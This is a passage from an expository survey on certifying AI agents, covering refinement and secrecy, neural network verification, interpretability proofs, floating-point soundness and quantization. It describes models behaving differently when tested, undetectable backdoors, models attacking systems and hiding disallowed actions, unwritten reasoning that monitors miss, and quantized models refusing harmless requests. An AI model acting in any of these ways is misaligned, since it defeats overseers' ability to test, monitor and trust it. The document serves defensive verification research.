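Refinement can fail to preserve secrecy, a problem security researchers call the refinement paradox. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, illustrates it with two programs. "Choose v from T" sets a visible variable v to any value in a set T, which reveals nothing about a hidden variable h. "Set v to h" is a classical refinement of that program, since h is one of the values in T, but it reveals h completely. McIver and Morgan reply that this is not a paradox, because refinement preserves only the properties that its definition tracks, and ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

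The problem is that "choose" has two meanings. It can let the implementer pick any value, or it can describe uncertainty that should remain when the program runs. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) describes a famous computer scientist who objected to refinement calculi because they confuse the two, and who years later published a proof that benefited from the confusion. The implementation with only tA and dB is acceptable if "A or B" lets the implementer pick, but wrong if it means that the answer must stay unpredictable whether or not the claim is a test.

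Morgan adds a third component to each state, the shadow H, which is the set of values that h could have, given what the observer has seen. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but must not shrink it. In the testing example, let h be the situation, t or d, and let v be the answer. After "choose v from {A, B}", an observer who sees the answer still considers both situations possible, so H = {t, d}. After "if t, answer A; otherwise answer B", an observer who sees A knows that it was a test, so H = {t}. This refinement is not allowed because the shadow has shrunk. Of the nine combinations above, only the three that offer the same range of answers in both situations are allowed. Nobody in the shop needs to keep the test secret. Secrecy is used here to express independence, because the answer can reveal the situation only if the answer depends on the situation.

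Morgan's observer also sees which branch of the program runs. A program that checks whether it is in a test, and then chooses freely between A and B in either branch, therefore counts as revealing the result of that check. Engineers refine programs one piece at a time, so one engineer could replace the choice in the test branch with A while another replaces the choice in the other branch with B. Each replacement is valid by itself, but together they make the answer depend on whether the program is in a test. To allow such local changes, the theory has to treat the check itself as a leak.

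The shadow records which answers are possible but not how often they occur. Suppose an agent can answer A or B, and answers A in 99% of tests but in 1% of real cases. It would pass, because both answers are possible in both situations. Certifying a language model would therefore also require comparing probabilities.

*Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) applies the shadow to a public flight tracker. If planes visibly detour around a location, viewers can infer that it is sensitive. In the secured design, the tracker shows the plane on its planned route and stores its real position in a hidden field, so the shadow does not shrink.

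Another remedy ties the simulation to the security policy. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give two versions of a "send" function that both refine the same specification. The insecure version notifies the sender when the recipient's queue is full. The recipient can then signal back by filling or emptying its queue, even though the policy allows information to flow only from sender to recipient. In their method, if an implementation step makes a difference that an observer can see, the matching abstract step must do so too. The policy must also treat both steps alike. They used the method to check a multicore standard for aircraft operating systems, found two covert channels already known from the single-core version, and proved a revised design secure. In their case studies, the proofs took little more work than ordinary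 refinement.

Coglio (2025), in *Pop-Refinement*, changes what engineers refine by making the specification a condition on whole programs. Each step narrows the set of acceptable programs until one remains. The condition can include a hyperproperty, such as "the answer does not depend on whether the system is being tested". If it does, the program that answers A in tests and B in deployment is excluded from the start, and no later step can bring it back.

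### Components in hostile surroundings

Engineers often link a verified component to unverified code. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco et al., 2018) describes a cryptographic library whose source language guarantees that the library's interface cannot leak a server's private key. If someone links the compiled library into a C application with a memory bug, an attacker who takes over the application can read the key directly from memory, even though the library's source code is correct and the compiler translated it faithfully.

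A component robustly satisfies a property if the property holds when the component is linked with any context, meaning any surrounding code. To preserve this for all trace properties, compilation must not make new attacks possible. Write P for the source component, P↓ for its compiled form, and C[P] for P running in context C. The condition is:

for every P, every low-level context C and every trace t, if C[P↓] can produce t, then C′[P] can produce t for some source-level context C′

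A proof about the source covers every context C′, so it also covers every attack on the compiled component. The refund agent's payment code needs this guarantee if it keeps approvals in a private variable, because a plug-in written in C and running in the same process could overwrite that variable, which no source-language context could do. Claims of the form "for every M" are robust claims about the scaffold, with the model as part of the context.

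The surrounding code may also cause harm directly. If the plug-in has the bank password, it can pay $600 without involving the payment code. Abate and colleagues discuss either blocking the surrounding code from performing dangerous actions or recording in the trace which component performed each action. The second option is weaker because it shows only that nobody can trick the payment code into overpaying, and the shop may still lose money through the plug-in.

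A compiler can robustly preserve every trace property without preserving noninterference. Abate and colleagues prove this with a toy compiler that makes private variables readable to other code. In any single run, a source-level context with the correct secret hard-coded could have produced the same trace. But if two runs have different secrets, one hard-coded value cannot match both. Protecting data from tampering is enough for trace properties, but noninterference also requires preventing other code from reading it. A plug-in that can read the agent's memory without altering it cannot break the spending limit, but it can leak customers' bank details.

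This distinction helps reconcile two statements about compilers. *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that the classic refinement behind compiler correctness does not preserve security properties. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) explains that a correct compiler does preserve subset-closed hyperproperties, including a form of noninterference. The 2019 result covers whole programs, and the only leaks it covers are those through inputs and outputs that the trace records. It does not cover hostile code that reads the program's memory.

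Stronger guarantees exist for some languages. *SecRef* (2025) proves that a verified program in F*, a language that supports proofs about code, keeps its guarantee when linked with arbitrary unverified code. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves the strongest criterion of Abate and colleagues for F* programs with input and output, and F* checked the proof. The proof assumes that the surrounding code obeys the target language's type rules, so it would not cover a C plug-in that can overwrite any part of memory.

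### Sorting alignment requirements

Engineers have to state a requirement precisely before they can decide what a transfer step must prove. For example, "honest report" could mean that the agent says a refund went through only if the payment record shows it, which is a safety property. It could also mean that if the agent knows a payment failed, it says so. This is a hyperproperty, because what the agent knows depends on other possible traces. In Morgan's logic, an observer knows a fact if it holds in every state that the observer cannot rule out.

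Refinement can give an agent knowledge by removing traces. Suppose that in the abstract description a missing confirmation can mean either a failed payment or a lost message. An agent that stays silent is not concealing anything it knows. In an implementation that never loses messages, a missing confirmation always means that the payment failed, so an agent that stays silent is concealing a failure it knows about.

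Trace inclusion also does not restrict how often each trace occurs. Suppose the abstract agent mishandles each claim with probability 1 in 1,000. A detailed agent that mishandles every claim still refines it, because the abstract agent could produce any of those traces, however improbable. A transfer step for failure rates has to limit how much the probabilities change, as the nε bound does, and account for differences in the mix of claims.

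Code that monitors the agent while it runs cannot fill all these gaps. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) classifies agent guardrails as execution monitors, which cannot enforce requirements on an agent's purpose that compare separate executions. A monitor with a log of all claims could detect that Anna and Boris received different decisions on identical claims, because both decisions are in the same trace. But the log does not show what decision Anna would have received under another name, or what the agent would have done with her claim in a test.

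| Requirement | Kind of property | What a transfer step has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | Safety | Every trace of the detailed system is permitted, actions and amounts mean the same in both descriptions, and surrounding code has no other route to the action |
| Finishes the task | Liveness, or safety if there is a deadline | Internal steps cannot go on for ever, and tools and people eventually respond; for the ability to finish, a successful run of each required kind |
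| Honest report | Safety for "claims only what the record shows"; a hyperproperty that is not subset-closed for "discloses what it knows" | For claims, trace inclusion and a record that matches the facts; for disclosure, a new analysis of what the detailed agent can infer |
| Equal treatment | Subset-closed hyperproperty on pairs of traces | Trace inclusion, if the abstract description already guarantees equal decisions; otherwise, a proof about two copies of the detailed system |
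| Same conduct when tested | Subset-closed for "same answer"; possibilistic for "same range of answers" | The choice among permitted answers does not depend on any cue that separates tests from deployment |
| Failure rate below a bound | Hyperproperty with probabilities | A limit on how much the probability of failure can rise, including through a different mix of inputs |

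## Certifying the weights: proofs and explanations of a network's workings

Training settles the choices that a specification leaves open, and examining the weights is the most direct way to find out how.

The weights are also convenient to certify. They stay fixed between updates, an auditor with access can inspect every number, and a checksum can confirm that a shop is running the certified copy. One proof would apply to every deployment of a given version, since they all share the same weights. A proof can also cover untested inputs, which matters if an agent behaves differently when tested.

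### Claims about every input in a region

Neural network verification is the field that tries to produce such proofs. Its claims have the form

for every x in R, f(x) satisfies P

where f is the mapping that the weights define, R is a set of inputs, and P is a condition on the output. The refund rule, as stated for the weights, already has this form, with R as the set of encoded claims that lack an approval.

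A small example shows how the proofs work. Suppose a network suggests a refund in dollars from a single number x, between 0 and 1, that rates how badly an item is damaged. It has two neurons, and each applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(800x)

h₂ = ReLU(800x − 400)

refund = h₁ − h₂

The refund rises with the damage until it reaches $400 and then stays there. The task is to prove that it never exceeds $500.

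Interval propagation, the simplest kind of abstract interpretation, computes the range of each unit in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x lies between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 800. 800x − 400 lies between −400 and 400, so h₂ lies between 0 and 400. The largest refund these ranges allow is 800 − 0 = 800, so the proof fails. This bound combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 0, though no single item has both damage ratings.

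One remedy is to cut the region into pieces. Up to x = 0.5, h₂ is zero and the refund is at most $400. On a piece from a to b above 0.5, the upper bound is 400 + 800(b − a), so pieces one eighth wide bring it down to $500. Five pieces are enough here, but a network with ten inputs, each cut into eight, would need more than a billion pieces.

A better remedy is to split on whether the second neuron is active, and keep the formulas. If it is inactive, the refund is 800x, which is at most 400. If it is active, the refund is 800x − (800x − 400), which is exactly 400. These two cases complete the proof. The strongest verification tools also carry linear formulas through the layers as bounds, and split into cases when the bounds are too loose. But n neurons that could be either active or inactive can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

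In the worst case this growth is hard to avoid. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 3-SAT, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) equals 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A network can add up the first kind of term over all clauses and the second over all variables, and some input makes both sums zero exactly when the clauses have a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

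### What the tools could prove in 2026

Some networks are easier to verify than the worst case, and the yearly competition gives a good picture of what is practical. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 verification problems. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Claim to settle | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of an image | 18 of 18, all true |
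| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives slight changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule across a range of flight situations | 186 of 186, of which 47 false |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080, of which 662 false |

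When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and some checks never finished. Three tools have now settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, came from two months of work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but each claim about it covers only a single image and its near neighbours. The ACAS Xu claims cover far more of what the networks might encounter, but those networks have only five inputs. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. Their designers had to cut them to two or three layers, with three attention heads each, to make them verifiable.

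The sentence classifiers are the most similar to the refund agent. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. Ladner and colleagues explain that each region is the smallest box containing the lists for one sentence and a set of rewordings. The proof therefore does not verify the language model that produces the lists. It does not cover a new rewording that the model places outside the box, and some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

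For the refund rule, R contains every way of writing a claim without an approval, so it is not a neighbourhood of any one text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Someone would also have to define what counts as an approval, because a customer can type "the manager has approved this".

A verification tool's answer is also only as reliable as the tool. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reproducible counterexample, but a tool that reports "true" does not have to supply a proof that others can check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 vision transformer claims as true, far more than the winner could prove. The benchmark is little help in checking ACT's answers,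 because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. A certificate based on such a tool should list the tool's correctness among its assumptions.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

A verification tool works through a network's arithmetic without using any information about what each part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts are for by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that a person can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether this understanding could make proofs shorter.

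They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single layer with one attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the input contributes to the output. The head turned out to favour large numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The model then copies the number that received the most attention.

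Each proof shows that a model's average accuracy over all inputs is at least b. It consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The same argument can therefore serve all 151 models. A proof's length is the number of operations the program needs.

Brute force runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A second strategy uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It examines only inputs with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst about their order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Strategies that rely on more of the explanation need as few as about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them prove only about 70%. Some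 of the 102 strategies proved lower bounds under 0.001%, which are useless because guessing would achieve more than 1%.

Bounds become loose because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof must allow for the largest error that the unexplained parts could cause. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and say that the way they compound is a key challenge.

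Average accuracy is also the wrong thing to prove for the refund rule. To show that a model makes no mistakes on 16.8 million inputs, one would have to prove that its accuracy is above 1 − 1/16,800,000. With a lower bound of 95.3%, the model could be wrong on almost 800,000 of them.

Later work extends the method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer helps a network add numbers as on a clock face, a step earlier explanations had not examined, and backs the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to score explanations from any source, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

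In 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlined how one might, in principle, build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a trained tool that redescribes a network's internal activity as a combination of features. If layer l can magnify an existing error by a factor of at most Kₗ and adds a new error of at most δₗ, then the error after it satisfies

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01 at every layer, the bound after ten layers is already above 10. Part of δ arises because the proof follows one feature at a time, although features interact. If one feature sends +1 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −1, their separate effects add up to 1 + 0 = 1, but together they produce ReLU(0) = 0. The paper defines a measure of this interaction error, and researchers could try to reduce the error when they train the crosscoder.

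Other researchers prove statements about the explanation itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that an observation about attention on one input also holds for all inputs within a set distance. Such a method might show that a head in the refund model keeps attending to the approvals entry when the input changes slightly. This claim would again be local, and a model may attend to an entry without obeying it.

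### Causal abstraction: refinement read upwards

In ordinary refinement, engineers start with an abstract machine and show that a program conforms to it, whereas interpretability researchers start with a trained network and look for an algorithm it implements. Causal abstraction defines when a network implements an algorithm, and it closely resembles the refinement mapping.

Suppose someone proposes that the refund model uses two variables, "large" (the amount is above $500) and "approved", and refuses whenever a claim is large and not approved. A map τ computes these variables from the network's internal activity. One then intervenes. For instance, one runs the network on an approved claim, copies the activity that τ reads as "approved = true", and inserts it into a run on an unapproved $600 claim. In the algorithm, setting "approved" to true makes the claim payable, so the network should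 now pay as well. In general, for every input x and every intervention i on the network with a counterpart i′ on the algorithm,

τ(N(x; i)) = A(x; i′)

Here N(x; i) is the network's state after running on x with intervention i, and A(x; i′) is the algorithm's state after running on x with intervention i′. Intervening and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then intervening.

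A refinement mapping only has to match the steps that the system can take by itself. The interventions make the requirement stricter, because they put the network into states that might never arise from any customer's message. Researchers usually check the equation on a sample of inputs and interventions, which tests it but doesn't prove it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a fundamental objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. For example, if the network's internal activity still contains enough information to reconstruct the customer's message, a complicated map can reconstruct it, compute whether there was an approval, and output the answer as the value of "approved", even though the network itself might never compute whether there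 was one.

Strange maps do no harm in formal refinement. Abadi and Lamport even add artificial variables to make a mapping possible, because the mapping is only used to prove something about visible behaviour. The same would hold here if someone proved the equation for every input and fixed the meaning of the outputs in advance. Then, if the algorithm never overpays, the network wouldn't either, however contrived τ was. The objection matters when researchers have checked only a sample or want to know what happens inside the network. A sufficiently flexible map can fit the sample without showing how the network will handle the next claim.

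The usual answer is to allow only linear maps, which read each variable as a weighted sum of neuron activities. This excludes maps that run the algorithm themselves, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without some assumption of this kind. Another possible answer comes from compact proofs. If the length of a proof includes the steps needed to compute the map, a map that runs the whole algorithm does not make the proof shorter.

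Researchers can also try the same procedure on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. A certificate that cites an explanation should report at least that comparison.

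Some recent findings do favour simple maps. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that most neurons have a single identifiable role. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of layer raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The remaining error matters more for certification than for general understanding, because if an agent overpays on one claim in 100,000, the cause could lie in activity that contributes almost nothing to average performance.

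### What the impossibility theorems cover

Christiano defines alignment in terms of what a system is trying to do. The same behaviour can come from different aims, which is one reason to look inside the network. But there is no agreed formula over weights that is true exactly when a network is trying to do what its operator wants. The provable claims are about outputs, or about internal variables that someone has defined through a map.

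Even if such a formula existed, Rice's theorem would rule out a general procedure for checking whether any given program satisfies it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reproduces the standard proof. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program is aligned. Given any program X with an input w, and a program Q known to be aligned, one can write a new program that runs X on w, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. If X finishes, the new program is aligned. If X never finishes, the new program never responds, which does not count as aligned. If never responding does count as aligned, the proof uses a misaligned Q instead. Either way, the algorithm could be used to decide whether X finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

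The argument does not apply to one fixed network. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that Rice's theorem concerns only procedures that must judge every function. A single pass through a network also takes a fixed number of steps, so it cannot contain an arbitrary program X that may never finish. If the input has a maximum length, someone could in principle run the network on every possible text, but with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts this would take far too much computation.

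In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude from Rice's theorem that alignment should come from a system's architecture, which should also guarantee that the system always halts. But guaranteed halting doesn't by itself make alignment decidable. Consider a refund program that, on claim number n, runs another program X for n steps and overpays if X has finished by then. The refund program halts on every claim, yet deciding whether it will ever overpay means deciding whether X ever finishes. Limiting the number of claims as well as the number of steps removes the problem, because it leaves only finitely many cases.

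A theorem from cryptography may be more troubling for an auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a malicious developer who trains a model for someone else and hides a backdoor in it, so that specially altered inputs produce the output the developer wants. The paper shows that a developer can add to any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the model. For certain training methods, even someone with the weights and training data cannot detect it. The developer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

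These results assume that standard cryptography is secure, and the stronger one covers particular training methods, not language models in general. Where it applies, it limits proofs as well as inspection. If an auditor could efficiently prove that clean models have no inputs of the kind the backdoor exploits, the same method would fail on backdoored models. The auditor could then tell the two apart, which the stronger result rules out. A certificate for such weights would have to rest partly on how they were produced, including who controlled the random numbers.

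### Interpretability as evidence for a certificate

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult, while more immediate needs have grown. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

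Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. These two changes of direction make a certificate based on a full explanation of a frontier model unlikely in the next few years. Complete explanation may still be possible, though, and Goodfire's results give some reason to keep trying.

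Partial explanations may still be useful as evidence. An investigator who traces an overpayment to an internal feature can check whether retraining removed that feature. Lindsey also describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor examines one run at a time, so it can flag a suspicious refund but cannot establish anything about future claims. It is also part of the scaffold, so a certificate that relies on it has to cover the agent as well as the weights.

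## From the stored weights to the model that users reach

Most proofs about a network's weights treat the network as a function on real numbers, with exact sums and products. No computer runs that function. When the shop sends a customer's message to a provider, the provider's machines compute with rounded numbers and process many customers' messages together. The shop receives the output of this served model, which can differ from what the proof's function would give.

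### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

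2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both equal 1.

A network computes sums with thousands of terms, and on a busy server the order of addition can change from one request to the next. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) traces this to batching, in which providers process several requests at once to keep their chips busy. For a batch of one, a chip may split a sum of four numbers between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For a larger batch, each processor can add a whole sum in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

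The difference is usually harmless, but it can change a whole response because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before. Suppose the tokens that begin "pay" and "escalate" have almost the same score. A change in the last digit can decide between them, and the rest of the response follows from that choice. Whether a customer gets a refund may then depend on which other customers wrote at the same moment. Fixing the random numbers used to pick tokens doesn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements in which the best and worst of several supposedly identical runs of a hosted model differed by up to 70% in task score.

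Strictly speaking, the served model has a set of possible outputs for each input rather than a single one, so a proof about the model has to cover the whole set.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verification tool is sound if it never reports a false property as true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A tool is theoretically sound if the properties it reports as true hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given its precision, hardware, software and order of operations.

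They prove that the first does not imply the second, and the sums above show why. A tool that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right gets 1. Careful tools widen their bounds whenever they round, but no step here needs rounding, so the bounds stay at 1. A server that adds in the other order gets 0. Using exact arithmetic in the tool would not help, because the tool would still describe a network that nobody runs.

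Szász and colleagues then built networks for recognising handwritten digits that work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They tried eight verification tools, including β-CROWN, which the winner of the 2026 competition builds on. All eight caught the easiest network, and four caught a harder one, which the paper attributes to luck. None caught the other two kinds. One of these never failed in the eight environments tested. A practically sound tool would still have to flag it, because another environment could add numbers in the order that makes it fail.

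Jia and Rinard (2020) reported an earlier and narrower result in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They applied MIPVerify, one of the eight tools above, to ordinary trained networks. For several implementations of the same network, they found images that the implementation misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled such images out. They also misled a second tool, CROWN, by choosing the network's weights. According to Szász and colleagues, this approach works only if the tool and the deployed network use different precision.

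The risk from rounding depends largely on who supplies the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a tool with a machine-checked proof that it is correct in exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained image networks, a search at the usual distances found no false certificates. When an adversary controlled the weights, the search found 24, 204 and 370. An organization that trusts its developer can probably treat rounding as a small risk to a proved property, but an auditor who receives weights from a stranger cannot make that assumption.

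### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to prove something about the arithmetic that the server performs. Murray keeps the proof about real numbers and adds a bound on rounding. Suppose the network prefers its answer on some input to any other answer by a margin m, and this margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, every input within distance r gets the same answer if m > Lr. In floating point, rounding may distort the margin by up to E₁ at the original input and up to E₂ at the other one, so the condition becomes

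m > Lr + E₁ + E₂

The errors build up from layer to layer, as in the crosscoder proof. The underlying bound for sums holds for any order of addition.

A stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of test images that Murray could certify fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For one that classifies small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, and measuring the network at higher precision before deployment raised it to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs.

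The standard error bound for sums, which *TAO* (2025) derives, helps explain that failure. For n numbers added one after another, the rounding error is at most γ times the sum of their absolute values, where

γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error in a single rounding. For 1,000 terms, γ is about 0.006% with 32-bit numbers but 95% with 16-bit ones. Beyond 2,048 terms, the 16-bit formula gives no bound at all. Language models commonly store their numbers in 16 bits, although chips often add them up in 32.

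Engineers could instead verify the program that implements the network, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%.

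Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, so adding numbers means adding integers, and the sum is the same in any order unless it grows too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention this option, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which use numbers with few digits. But converting a network to fixed point changes it, so the engineers then have to prove the property for the converted network and check that it still performs its task.

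Deterministic inference makes the server add numbers in the same order every time. A verification tool can then be practically sound if it follows that order and the server's rounding rules. The usual method fixes one order for all batch sizes, which prevents the chip from using the fastest order for each. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, fixing the order raised the time for one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for deterministic output in a batch of 11 slowed the whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues' own system pads every generation batch to the same size and processes each prompt alone, which reduces the step to 32.6 milliseconds.

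Server software can produce different token scores for identical requests even in a "deterministic" mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define determinism for a fixed model and configuration as the requirement that two requests with the same prompt and random seed produce identical token scores, bit for bit, at every position that both reach. This is a hyperproperty, here a property of pairs of runs rather than of single runs. They tested four such configurations of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, on two models. On one of the models, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test.

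Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, with about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of engine code. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either server's normal mode. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and it doesn't apply to a different precision, compiler version or kind of hardware. It also doesn't show that the outputs are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

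### Quantization and fine-tuning after certification

Providers also change models on purpose. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. If a provider quantizes the weights, a proof about the original weights no longer applies. Only testing the quantized model can show whether earlier test results still hold, and average scores can hide most of the change.

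*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 320 harmful requests before and after quantizing the cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far. These are the results at 4 bits, with the percentages converted into numbers of requests:

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused before but answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 233 | 234 | 1 |
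| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 209 | 208 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 114 | 107 | 23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 120 | 123 | 19 |

Mixtral refused slightly more requests overall after quantization, but it answered 19 that it had refused before. At 2 bits, total refusals also fell sharply, and Gemma refused only 13% of the requests.

Quantization can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The refund agent, for example, might reject honest claims. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that several small models together refused 18.6% of 250 safe prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in a larger model from the same family. No change at 8 bits was statistically significant. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews earlier audits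 and also finds effects in both directions, depending on the model and the method. So nobody can assume that quantization makes a model safer or less safe without testing that model in that format.

A simple statistic from *RADE* (2026) is better at exposing such changes than a comparison of totals. It is the probability that two versions handle the same request differently:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

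For Mistral, refusals fell by 7, or about 2% of the requests. But 23 refusals became answers and 16 answers became refusals, so D is 39/320, or about 12%. The shop could compute D for its three outcomes: pay, refuse, and pass to a person. It would still have to check the amounts separately, because a payment that changes from $80 to $800 still counts as "pay".

Fine-tuning trains the weights further, and an adapter is a small trained add-on that adjusts them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from both theory and experiments, that tests of a model's responses cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. To see how this can happen, take a toy network that suggests a refund of a × b × x dollars, where x is a damage rating between 0 and 1. The refund is 400x whether a = 1 and b = 400 or a = 400 and b = 1, so no test of the outputs can tell the two networks apart. Now suppose an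 update adds 1 to a. The first network suggests 800x, which exceeds $500 on badly damaged items, while the second suggests 401x. The update acts on the weights, where the networks differed all along, and the tests covered only the mapping from inputs to outputs. A shop that adds an adapter therefore has to retest the model, however well the model did before.

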